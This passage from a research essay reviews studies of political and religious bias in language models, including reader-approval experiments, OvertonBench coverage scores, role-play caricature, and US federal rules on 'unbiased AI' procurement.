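| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

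The balanced answer was the most neutral by this definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer was the most neutral on more than three. Four of the five models gave ordinary answers that pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's ordinary answers pleased both sides about equally on average, but they leaned towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation. On almost every issue, some other answer pleased one side more than Grok's did without pleasing the other side less.

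The first two rows are the most relevant to an ideological Turing test because the instructions were close to what a tester would ask of an impostor. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to argue from the perspective of people on one side, to state their arguments as facts instead of attributing them to "supporters", and to leave out disclaimers. Conservatives approved of the conservative case almost exactly as much as liberals approved of the liberal one, and both scores are close to plain agreement (0.75). GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have satisfied each side about equally well when it argued for that side, although liberals liked its ordinary answers more than conservatives did.

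The participants' comments support this. Among the one-sided answers that people liked, readers praised about a third for stating their own view accurately, sometimes more clearly than they had themselves. Rapoport wanted critics to earn the same compliment from their opponents. A language model sorted these comments into categories, so the proportion is approximate. The study had no human-written statements for comparison, so statements by real conservatives might also have scored 0.74, or they might have scored 0.90.

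#### Balance and acceptance

Approving of a balanced answer is different from accepting a statement of one's own view. A conservative may approve of the answer because of its tone, its brevity or the fact that it mentions her side at all, even if she would reject the conservative paragraph on its own as a weak version of her view. She may also accept every word of that paragraph and still disapprove of the answer because of the paragraph next to it.

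The abortion results suggest that the second reaction is common. On average across the 20 issues, moving from a one-sided answer to a balanced one reduced a side's approval by less than 10 per cent. Among people who thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, approval fell by 26 per cent. The two paragraphs were equally long, and Stray and colleagues attribute losses this large to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. To someone who believes that abortion kills a child, treating its legality as an open question on which reasonable people disagree already concedes something important. Liberals could react the same way, and their approval fell by 14 per cent on moving money from the police to social services. One supporter of public schools rejected a balanced answer on vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

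When participants were asked whether "This AI response is fair", they rated one-sided answers in their own favour as highly as balanced ones, or slightly higher. This suggests that many people call an answer fair when it agrees with them, so a developer who asks users whether its model is fair may mostly be measuring whether they agree with its answers.

A developer could therefore raise a balanced-approval score without improving the model's grasp of either side, for example by giving it a gentler tone. Stray and colleagues hope that partisan readers will prevent this by withholding approval from weak arguments for their own side. That is plausible for familiar arguments about gun control but seems less likely for natural law, since many opponents of abortion have never studied the natural-law case and wouldn't notice a mistake in it.

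Their method avoids one problem with political questionnaires. It sorts people separately on each issue, so someone can support unions and oppose abortion without counting as a centrist. In their data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right division. But the method still divides each issue into only two sides, so it treats religious and secular opponents of abortion as the same kind of judge.

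### Whether people find their own view in an answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues let the participants define the viewpoints. Their test, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, which here means the set of reasonable answers to a question. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person gave their own view, in a sentence or two, on three of 60 questions about subjects including politics, religion, family and work. They then read answers from eight models and rated each one from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"

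Participants also voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers used these votes to group people who agreed with one another, and treated each group as holding one view. A model's answer covers a view if the group that holds it gives the answer an average rating of at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". The score for one question is the share of people's views that the answer covers. With W(x) as the set of views on question x and M(x) as the model's answer:

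Coverage(M, x) = (1/|W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}, summed over every view y in W(x)

The term in braces counts as 1 if the answer covers view y and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is its average coverage across all questions. On gun control, for example, the participants fell into six groups, so an answer that satisfied two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each view by the number of people who hold it. If those two groups made up 66 per cent of the participants, the weighted score would be 0.66.

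Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer satisfied a little over a third of the groups. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Gemma 3 lowest. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models satisfied its holders would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version of the score, every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

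OvertonBench lets the holders of a view decide whether an answer represents it, which is close to the veto that Cantwell Smith wanted to give believers. But it rewards a single answer for including many views, whereas an ideological Turing test measures how well an answer states one view. A superb defence of the Second Amendment that satisfied only one of the six groups would score 0.17 on gun control. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls the ability to include many views Overton pluralism and the ability to state a chosen one steerable pluralism. It warns that a model can change its answer when someone names a group and still rely on a stereotype of that group.

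The finding that models covering more views tend to seem less neutral rests on weak evidence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with readers' ratings of slant from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, using the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, which could easily occur by chance with only seven models. Still, OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on these questions, and readers in the slant study had ranked it among the most biased models.

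Reducing a model's political lean may not broaden the range of views it covers. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 did. But on OvertonBench, the older Llama 3.3 covered more views on both political and other questions.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with the range of claims that people make in real online discussions. It finds that the answers cover less of that range once a user reveals her beliefs, and treats this as a kind of flattery. A Catholic who says she is Catholic might therefore get a more Catholic answer and learn less about why others disagree. Measuring coverage of the wider discussion can't show whether that answer would present the Catholic position well.

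### Using a model to predict readers' judgements

Surveys of this size are expensive, so researchers would like to replace the readers with a model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings that people had given on the 15 political questions. This is a better check than comparing one model grader with another, because human ratings are a standard independent of the models.

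For each prediction, Gemini's input included what the person had written about the issue and how they had rated other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other seven ratings. So most of the accuracy came from the person's tendency to give high or low ratings, and Gemini's reading of the answer added little.

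The researchers also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores that models earned from people and from Gemini, but this figure is misleading as evidence that Gemini could replace people when ranking models. In each comparison, the researchers replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. When all eight models are ranked by Gemini's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh, would have come first.

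Gemini's errors also differed slightly by the participants' political party. The researchers recommend the automatic version as an aid during development, not as a replacement for people. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to cover more views and scores them on OvertonBench with a model as judge. But selecting for a judge's approval, even during development, may produce answers that score higher with the judge than with the people whose ratings it is supposed to predict.

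Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet accurately predict users' perceptions. Newer models may do better, but each one needs to be checked against human readers. For traditionalist positions, those readers have to include traditionalists, because a model that accurately predicts the average American's perceptions could still be wrong about those of a small religious group.

### Where religious conservatives appear in the results

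None of these three reader studies reports its main results separately for religious or social conservatives. The slant study compares Democrats with Republicans. Poole-Dayan and colleagues group people by their votes on each question and break down Gemini's errors by sex, ethnicity and party. Stray and colleagues control for age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment, but not religion. The closest result is the reaction of people who want abortion to be illegal, many of whom are presumably religious.

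*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found the same gap more broadly. Among the 29 papers that met its strictest criteria, it identified none that measured how well a model covers the range of views within a demographic or social group. It found nine assessments of whether a model can answer as a particular group would. These are closer to an ideological Turing test, but such work can compare a model's answers with survey data without showing any statements to members of the group.

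The existing samples are also too small to fill the gap afterwards. OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question. If one in ten were conservative evangelicals, six people would have to represent the whole group. Stray and colleagues had about 1,500 ratings on each issue, but they divided them among eight kinds of answer and two sides. That leaves roughly 90 opponents of abortion who read GPT-5.4's case against it, spread over ten prompts, with perhaps a few dozen evangelicals and almost certainly too few integralists to analyze.

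The researchers have published their questions and all 1,600 answers, so repeating the abortion part of the study with several hundred churchgoers would be fairly simple. Adding cases written by human opponents of abortion, without telling readers which ones people wrote, would make it an ideological Turing test.

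## How a model's ability to argue a position relates to its default stance

GPT-5.4's ordinary answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, but when researchers told it to argue for one side, liberals and conservatives approved about equally of the arguments for their own side. For that model, at least, leaning toward one side by default didn't prevent it from making an argument the other side liked. Results may differ for other models, positions and prompts, and there are three hypotheses about what could happen.

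Suppose a model usually answers questions about family life in secular terms. A user asks it to argue, as a religious conservative would, that grown children have a duty to care for their ageing parents at home.

*Independence* is the hypothesis that a model can argue any well-documented view, whatever its default stance. Its training text includes sermons and church newsletters as well as advice columns. Later training changes which voice the model uses when nobody asks for a particular one, but may leave the others intact. If so, religious conservatives should accept the model's case for their views as readily as one from a model with a religious default. The model could still argue a view badly if its training text includes very little by people who hold it.

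*Leakage* is the hypothesis that a model's default stance shows through in the argument it was asked to make, as caveats, weaker reasons, words the position's supporters wouldn't use, or a refusal. Later training rewards one way of answering over many thousands of examples, and the habit may persist when a user asks for something else.

*Illustration: leakage.*

> Many people find it rewarding to care for a parent at home. It can bring relatives closer and protect older people from loneliness. It can also be a meaningful choice if you set boundaries and look after your own wellbeing.

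*Caricature* is the hypothesis that a model told to play a conservative exaggerates the role into a stereotype. The prompt "You are a religious conservative" names a group but gives no argument, so the model may rely on the traits that most distinguish the group in its training text. Those traits aren't necessarily the ones its members care about most, and the group's opponents wrote some of that text.

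*Illustration: caricature.*

> My father is the head of this family and his word is law. This selfish generation dumps its parents in homes because it has turned its back on God. A daughter's place is at her father's side. The Bible says so, and that's the end of it.

Many believers would reject both statements. The first presents a duty as a lifestyle choice. The second keeps the duty but reduces it to obedience, leaving out the gratitude and love that believers would probably mention first.

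The hypotheses also predict different errors on a scale of opinion. Suppose a model's default answer is 3 out of 10 and real adherents average 7. When the model plays an adherent, its answer should be near 7 under independence, about 5 under leakage, and about 9 under caricature. More than one hypothesis could be true of the same model, which might show leakage when asked for an argument and caricature when asked to play a character.

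### Arguing against the default

An experiment on persuasion provides some evidence for independence. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 and eight professional political consultants write short messages for and against the claims that American elections are rigged, that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. Some prompts told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, and others gave it no role. The 4,955 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. Apart from a control group, each participant read one message on each issue and then rated their support for the claim. The researchers collected the data in late 2023, so the results describe a model that is now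 obsolete.

The table shows how much further, in percentage points, GPT-4's messages moved readers than the consultants' messages did. In the role-play column, GPT-4 played a member of the reader's own party.

| Message | GPT-4 in a role | GPT-4 without a role |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Deportation is a good solution | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 5.9 | 6.3 |
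| Elections are not rigged | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| Deportation is a bad solution | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.2 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 clearly beat the consultants on the three right-leaning messages and roughly matched them on the others, where none of the differences was statistically significant. If a liberal default had weakened its conservative arguments, we might have expected the opposite. But all eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives, so the consultants wrote the right-leaning messages for the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no obvious sign that they put less effort into these, since their messages for both sides were similar in length, but people may write worse when they disagree with what they are writing. A Republican consultant might have matched or beaten GPT-4.

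Having GPT-4 play a role made no reliable difference overall to how persuasive its messages were. Messages it wrote as a member of the reader's own party were about one point more persuasive than messages it wrote without a role when they argued for a claim, and about one point less persuasive when they argued against it, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment measured whether messages changed people's opinions, not whether conservatives would accept a message as one of their own. A message can also argue for deportation without any religious premise or view about the purpose of the family, so success here doesn't show that GPT-4 could have made the case for caring for parents.

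*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested models on a much wider range of disputes. It used about 900 questions that divide people, from whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings to whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side. Another copy of the same model then marked each case out of 10 without seeing the opposing one. The two sides often got equal marks, which the researchers take as a sign that the models can argue opposing views equally well. Equal marks support the idea that this ability is independent of a model's default stance only if the marker can recognise a good argument from each side. A model that knows only the outline of the case for a historical Adam may give full marks to an argument that lacks detail.

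The Gospel Coalition claims that every platform can earn full marks when the prompt names a creed. This would be stronger evidence that a model's ability to argue a position is independent of its default stance, but the Coalition published no scores to support it. Nearly full marks are plausible, since each platform was probably trained on many orthodox answers to "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" and the name of a creed indicates which answer to give. But full marks would mean that expert scholars found nothing to improve, even in answers from platforms that had scored far below 80 without the extra instruction. The Coalition could check its claim by grading one answer from each of its seven platforms to each of its seven questions, 49 in all.

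Even if the Coalition is right, its claim covers a favourable case, because a creed is a short, famous text that settles what the answer must contain. Answering consistently with a creed is also easier than arguing as someone who believes it. The Nicene Creed doesn't address whether a woman should give up her job to look after her father, and postliberals have no creed for a user to name. Full marks would show that the platforms' poor default answers about the resurrection didn't come from ignorance, but not how well the platforms could extend a tradition to a new question.

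### Where the default shows through

A model arguing for one side may concede points to the other, so in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* Radharapu and colleagues had another copy of the model check that each case kept to its own side. The equal marks therefore reflect what a model can write with a checker, whereas a user who asks a chatbot for the case for home care usually gets an unchecked first draft, including any concessions.

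The same study found that a model's apparent stance depends on the task. When the researchers asked the models for their own answer and offered "debatable" as an option, the models often chose it. All five models picked a winner much more often when they compared a case for each side, even though they could declare a tie. The researchers also had two copies of a model debate for three rounds while a third copy judged. Replacing the debaters with a different model hardly changed how often the judge declared a tie, so the judge's tendencies seem to have mattered more than the quality of the arguments.

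A model can therefore give neutral answers and still favor one side when it has to compare arguments. Neutral answers also depended on the prompt, and GPT-4o often chose a side when it was given no neutral option.

The judges' reasons are worrying for traditionalists. They often favoured saving the most lives in moral dilemmas, and they relied on constitutional precedent when considering whether to remove "In God We Trust" from American currency. If precedent favoured the motto, a believer who wants to keep it because a nation owes God public honour would agree with such a judge's conclusion but not its reasoning. Companies that use models to rate answers during training could pass these preferences on to the next model, which is one way a default stance could spread into arguments that users request.

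*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) found that the effect of role prompts depended on the test. The researchers told three small models to adopt one of five American political positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right, and then gave them several political questionnaires. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, models playing the progressive left scored 2.4 points further left than models playing the centre, too large a gap to be chance. Training separate versions for each position widened the gap to 7.4 points. Role prompts had less effect on Political Coordinates, which runs from −100 to 100. Models playing the two most distant positions differed by only 4.2 points, which could have been chance. Training raised that difference to 28.5 points.

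Poor instruction-following may explain the weak result on Political Coordinates more simply than leakage does. The researchers describe their starting models as not tuned for specific tasks, and such models may follow instructions poorly. A model that ignores "You are a conservative" will give its usual answers even if it can easily imagine a conservative's. Current assistants follow instructions far better. The same role prompts also produced clearly different choices when the researchers' models decided which bills to support in a simulated Congress, so the default stance did not hold them back in every task.

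The persuasion experiment is also weak evidence of leakage. Readers correctly identified the party that GPT-4 was playing only 46 per cent of the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have represented the parties' beliefs inaccurately. But they had told it to avoid anything that would reveal its party, and sometimes to argue for a position that its party rejects. Readers might also have struggled to identify the party of a human consultant with those instructions.

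### When a role becomes a stereotype

The best evidence of caricature comes from a moral foundations questionnaire, which covers the five concerns in the 2012 study of moral stereotypes: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate their agreement with moral statements on a six-point scale. One statement is that a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with because it is his duty. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of 2,212 volunteers from a study published in 2009.

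The models answered first with no role, then from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, and finally as the subjects of 28 short biographies. Half of the biographies were built from traits common among liberals and half from traits common among conservatives. One conservative biography describes a 61-year-old Protestant in Iowa whose hardware store is losing business to online retailers.

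The models agreed with nearly everything more strongly than people did, which makes the raw averages hard to interpret. Subtracting one set of concerns from the other removes much of this habit:

contrast = average for loyalty, authority and purity − average for harm and fairness

Real conservatives have a higher contrast than real liberals. The table below combines the published averages, with several signs corrected because they conflict with other figures in the same paper. A positive number means the models had a higher contrast than the real group.

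| How the models answered | Compared with real liberals | Compared with real conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| No role | +1.08 | −0.25 |
| One-word role for that group | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Biographies for that group | −0.40 | +0.88 |

When the models were given a one-word role, the gap between their liberal and conservative answers was 1.37 points, close to the real gap of 1.33. With the biographies, it grew to 2.60, about twice the real gap. People in the 2012 study also exaggerated the gap, imagining it to be about two and a half times its real size. The models may have learned this exaggerated picture from people who believe it.

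Most of the overshoot was on the conservative side. The conservative biographies raised the models' scores for authority and purity to almost 1.4 points above those of real conservatives. They also lowered the scores for harm and fairness below what the models scored without a role. A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain why some scores rose and others fell.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report standardised differences of 2.64 for authority and 2.30 for purity, which are very large by the standards of psychology. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, so it can be large because the gap is wide or because the answers are very alike. Both seem to be true here. The authority gap was about three times as wide with the biographies as with the one-word role, but the standardised difference was more than five times as large. The fictional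 conservatives apparently agreed with one another much more than real conservatives do.

Some of this may not be caricature. The biographies themselves contain stereotypes. In one, a young factory worker's father tells him he is working with his hands "like a real man should". The comparison group may also be wrong. The volunteers had a median age of 32, and a 61-year-old Protestant shopkeeper in rural Iowa may really care more about authority and purity than the average conservative among them. A fair test would compare each fictional person with real people who share the same traits.

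The prompt for the one-word role told the models to take the conservative perspective "while not centering or emphasizing this theme", which may have weakened the role's effect. The models' answers in that role differed significantly from their ordinary answers only on fairness. So it is hard to tell whether the models portrayed conservatives accurately or mostly gave their usual answers, which on this questionnaire were already closer to conservatives' answers than to liberals'.

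A questionnaire can't show how the exaggeration would sound in an argument. The paper also describes earlier work by Simmons, who asked models to judge actions from a liberal or conservative viewpoint and explain their verdicts. The models appealed more to the moral concerns associated with the viewpoint they were given. A good imitator would do that too, so only adherents could say whether the models exaggerated.

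#### Moderates who vote like hardliners

Paschalides and colleagues found another sign of overshoot when they asked their models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. They scored each model's choices on a left-right scale and compared them with those of real politicians in the same group. The table shows the results with role prompts alone, in standard deviations from the real average. Negative numbers mean the model's choices were too far left, and positive numbers mean they were too far right.

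| Position | Phi-2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Moderate left | −1.5 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| Centre | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Moderate right | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Conservative right | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The models did worst on the moderates, placing both kinds too far from the centre. When told to act as mainstream conservatives, they behaved too much like hardliners. A model with this weakness could miss the difference between a follower of Kirk and a more radical critic of liberalism.

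The test itself may have produced part of the result, because the prompts named the party of each bill's sponsor. A model could support every bill from its own side, which would make any moderate look extreme. The paper's appendix also gives a different average for moderate left politicians, and all three models would fall within one standard deviation of it. The result for the moderate left is therefore doubtful.

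Preference training may add to the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it can reduce the many opinions within a party to the most common one, so that a model playing a Republican always expresses the same views. The portrayal could then be a stereotype even if each view was accurate.

### Changing the default through training

Changing a model's default stance on one subject may also change its answers on others. Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics questions also moved it to the right on crime and the environment. They repeated the experiment with music, training the model on 100 questions about songs, artists and musical memories, with answers in the voice of a conservative working-class American who likes country music. When asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the music-trained model produced unprompted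 extreme content in 51 per cent of its answers, compared with 28 per cent for the economics-trained model and none for the original.

Liking country music doesn't imply extreme views of other groups. The model seems to have inferred a type of person from the training answers and then filled in the rest of that person's opinions. It produces this caricature without a role prompt because the stereotype has become part of its default stance.

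The inferred person isn't always a standard conservative. A version trained to write about classical music like a snobbish professor moved right on transgender people but left on the environment. The researchers suggest that such a character doesn't fit neatly on either political side. A model might make similar guesses about a Thomist or an orthodox Rabbi, whose opinions fit American parties just as poorly, but the study didn't test this.

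Prompting had narrower effects than training. When the researchers put five of the right-leaning economics answers in the prompt instead of training GPT-4.1 on them, the model moved right on economics by almost as much but barely moved on most other subjects. When they told it to be an economist who values market efficiency, its tone changed strongly, but its views changed less coherently. In a test of whether a model can voice traditionalist positions, a conservative tone could therefore fool a judge who is reading quickly.

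It also matters to a religious school choosing between a tutor that follows written instructions and one trained on the school's own material. The trained tutor would probably keep its new outlook more reliably, but it might also pick up opinions that nobody at the school holds. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant training reduced these unintended shifts. The model trained on right-leaning economics then differed significantly from the original in only two of ten areas, but the model trained on left-leaning economics still differed in all ten.

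Paschalides and colleagues deliberately trained models to take political positions by default. They collected about 250,000 recorded statements by American politicians, sorted the politicians by which bills they had sponsored, and turned a selection of the statements into questions and answers for each of five positions. The trained versions expressed their positions even when the prompt named no ideology. On the co-sponsorship test, the Mistral version trained for the moderate right was about one standard deviation too far right. When the prompt also named its position, it was 2.5 standard deviations too far right. Naming the position seems to have turned an acceptable imitation into a stereotype, but it made little difference to the other two models.

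These experiments show that training can shift a model's default stance a long way. Their main results don't show whether a model trained to lean right becomes worse at arguing for the left, or vice versa. The independence and leakage accounts predict different outcomes here.

### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

Finished products from different companies differ in too many ways to show how a model's default stance relates to its ability to argue a position. Researchers should start with one openly available model trained only to predict text, and turn it into several assistants that differ as little as possible except in their defaults. One would usually answer questions about family and religion in secular terms, another in religious-conservative terms, and a third with a survey of opinions.

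If the researchers produce one of these defaults by training a version on essays by evangelicals, that version may argue better simply because it was trained on more evangelical writing. They could avoid this by having the model write several answers to each question and rewarding a different kind of answer in each version, so that no version receives new religious writing. They should also mix in plenty of ordinary tasks, given what happened with country music, and exclude the positions they plan to test from this stage.

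Each version would then respond to three prompts:

- *Neutral:* "What do grown children owe their parents?"
- *Role-play:* "You are a religious conservative. What do grown children owe their parents?"
- *Best case:* "Give the strongest case that grown children should care for their parents at home, using the reasons religious conservatives would give."

The neutral prompt checks that the defaults really differ. Adherents would judge the answers to the other two alongside genuine statements, without knowing which were which. Suppose they accept 62 per cent of the genuine statements. In this invented table, each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of acceptance for the model's statements:

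| Default | Prompt | Independence | Leakage | Caricature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | Best case | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Secular | Role-play | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Religious | Best case | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Religious | Role-play | 60% | 60% | 35% |

The two effects can be measured separately:

leakage = acceptance with a religious default − acceptance with a secular default, using the same prompt

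caricature = acceptance of the best case − acceptance of the role-play, using the same version

The table's leakage column shows an effect of 20 points, and its caricature column shows an effect of 25. Real results would probably be messier, because a role might remove the assistant's usual caveats but add stereotypes, leaving acceptance unchanged even though both effects were present.

To detect whether a role has replaced leakage with caricature, judges who reject a statement should say whether it goes further than they would, doesn't go far enough, or gives the wrong reason. For example, "His word is law" goes too far, and "a deeply meaningful choice" doesn't go far enough. The role has replaced leakage with caricature if complaints shift from "not far enough" to "too far" while their number stays the same.

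Every version should also argue the opposite position, that grown children may put their own careers and families first, and people who hold that view should judge the statements. If role-play makes these statements worse too, the models have a general problem with playing characters. If it worsens only the religious statements, the problem is more specific to how models portray religious conservatives.

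The experiment doesn't need to be very large to detect big effects. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 40 and 60 per cent would require about 95 independent verdicts on each kind of statement. For rates of 50 and 60 per cent, it would require about 385. The researchers would need more than this because verdicts on the same statement aren't independent.

Researchers could also test the original text predictor. Because it may not follow instructions, they could give it the first two sentences of an unpublished letter in which a churchgoer explains why she took her mother in, and let it write the rest. If adherents accepted these continuations but rejected what all the assistants wrote, later training would be hiding an ability the model already had. If they rejected the continuations too, the weakness would probably come from the training text, and changing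 the assistant's manner would be unlikely to fix it.

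## Whether passing would answer the charge of bias against traditionalists

Even if traditionalists accepted everything a model wrote on their behalf, people who call AI "woke" might not be satisfied. Their complaint is mostly about what models write when nobody has asked for a viewpoint.

### The charge and the federal rules

President Trump made the charge official on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort their answers. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include suppressing facts about race or sex and building in ideas such as critical race theory and "transgenderism". In its three examples, one model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, another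 refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and a third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

Of these examples, the picture of a pope comes closest to religion. Vice President JD Vance made a charge closer to the traditionalists' own in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that he accused the creators of nearly every major model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, of building secular and progressive views into the models' answers. He also wanted Congress to pass free speech protections, according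 to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*.

Under Trump's order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is a nonpartisan tool and does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

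Under that exception, a model may defend indissoluble marriage when one user asks for it and easy divorce when another does. The order also lets companies meet the neutrality rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so its neutrality rule names no particular dogma. It gives agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Companies must supply at least a use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guides for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that want more may request the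 results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's. The guidance does not require anyone to show a model's answers to people who hold the views in question. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that companies could evaluate themselves and that existing contracts would get little scrutiny.

The rules then changed in 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause in March and revised it in June after strong resistance from industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the version effective from 19 October mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding ideological judgements. Contractors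 must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time.

The Pentagon followed the original order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and includes template contract language. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

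"Unsolicited ideological content" could be hard to identify. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that Trump has also ordered an AI chatbot for the government's America.gov website. If someone asked the chatbot how to save a marriage, an automated test would probably flag advice to see a priest sooner than advice to see a therapist. A traditionalist might think that both answers assume a view of what marriage is.

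### From passing to fairness

Someone who wants to defend a model against the charge could argue like this:

1. A model biased against traditionalists would distort their views or refuse to state them.
2. A model whose statements traditionalists accept does neither.
3. So a model whose statements traditionalists accept is not biased against them.

If judges accept a model's account of a traditionalist position, that is evidence against distortion, but only for the positions, judges and prompts tested. Catholics might accept a model's case for their view of marriage while Jehovah's Witnesses reject its account of how they discipline members. A model might also write well only when given a researcher's detailed prompt, while most users would type a single line. Judges can also accept a factual mistake because they believe it themselves.

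The bigger problem is that a model can be biased without distorting a position or refusing to state it. A history teacher could explain the case for monarchy very well whenever a pupil asked, and still mark down every pupil who believed it. Models also mark essays, recommend books and summarise documents. If a parish secretary asks a model to shorten a newsletter and it cuts the prayer but keeps the yoga class, it has shown a bias that asking it to explain Catholic belief would not reveal.

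Trump's order supports the same conclusion. It exempts judgements that the user prompts, and an ideological Turing test measures how well a model writes when prompted. A perfect pass would therefore give very little evidence about whether a model complies with the neutrality principle.

Passing would still rebut one version of the complaint, that models can portray religious conservatives only as their critics describe them. Failing would support that version, but it wouldn't show that anyone at the company intended the bias. The cause might be a shortage of training text by people who hold the view. The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* quotes an April 2025 statement in which Meta acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and blamed training data.

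Vance infers what models will write from what their developers believe, but this inference is weak without evidence of how those beliefs got into the models. The New Republic's writer, a former employee of the liberal watchdog Media Matters, sees "zero evidence" that companies are secretly inserting their politics. That may be fair about the companies' intentions, but the slant itself is harder to dismiss because Democrats as well as Republicans saw most companies' models as left-leaning.

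A company that deliberately corrects for "wokeness" may not help traditionalists much either. The same article describes an analysis in which the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about economics and government, but left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion.

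### Why traditionalists might still object

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, observes that people now ask chatbots questions they once took to church, such as whether to leave a marriage. Few of them name a tradition when they ask, although around half of the Americans in the AllFaith researchers' survey expected answers to such questions to mention religion. A model that can argue like Aquinas on request will still give these people its ordinary answer. Someone who has never heard of natural law can't ask for that view, so an ability that appears only on request mainly serves people who already know what to ask for.

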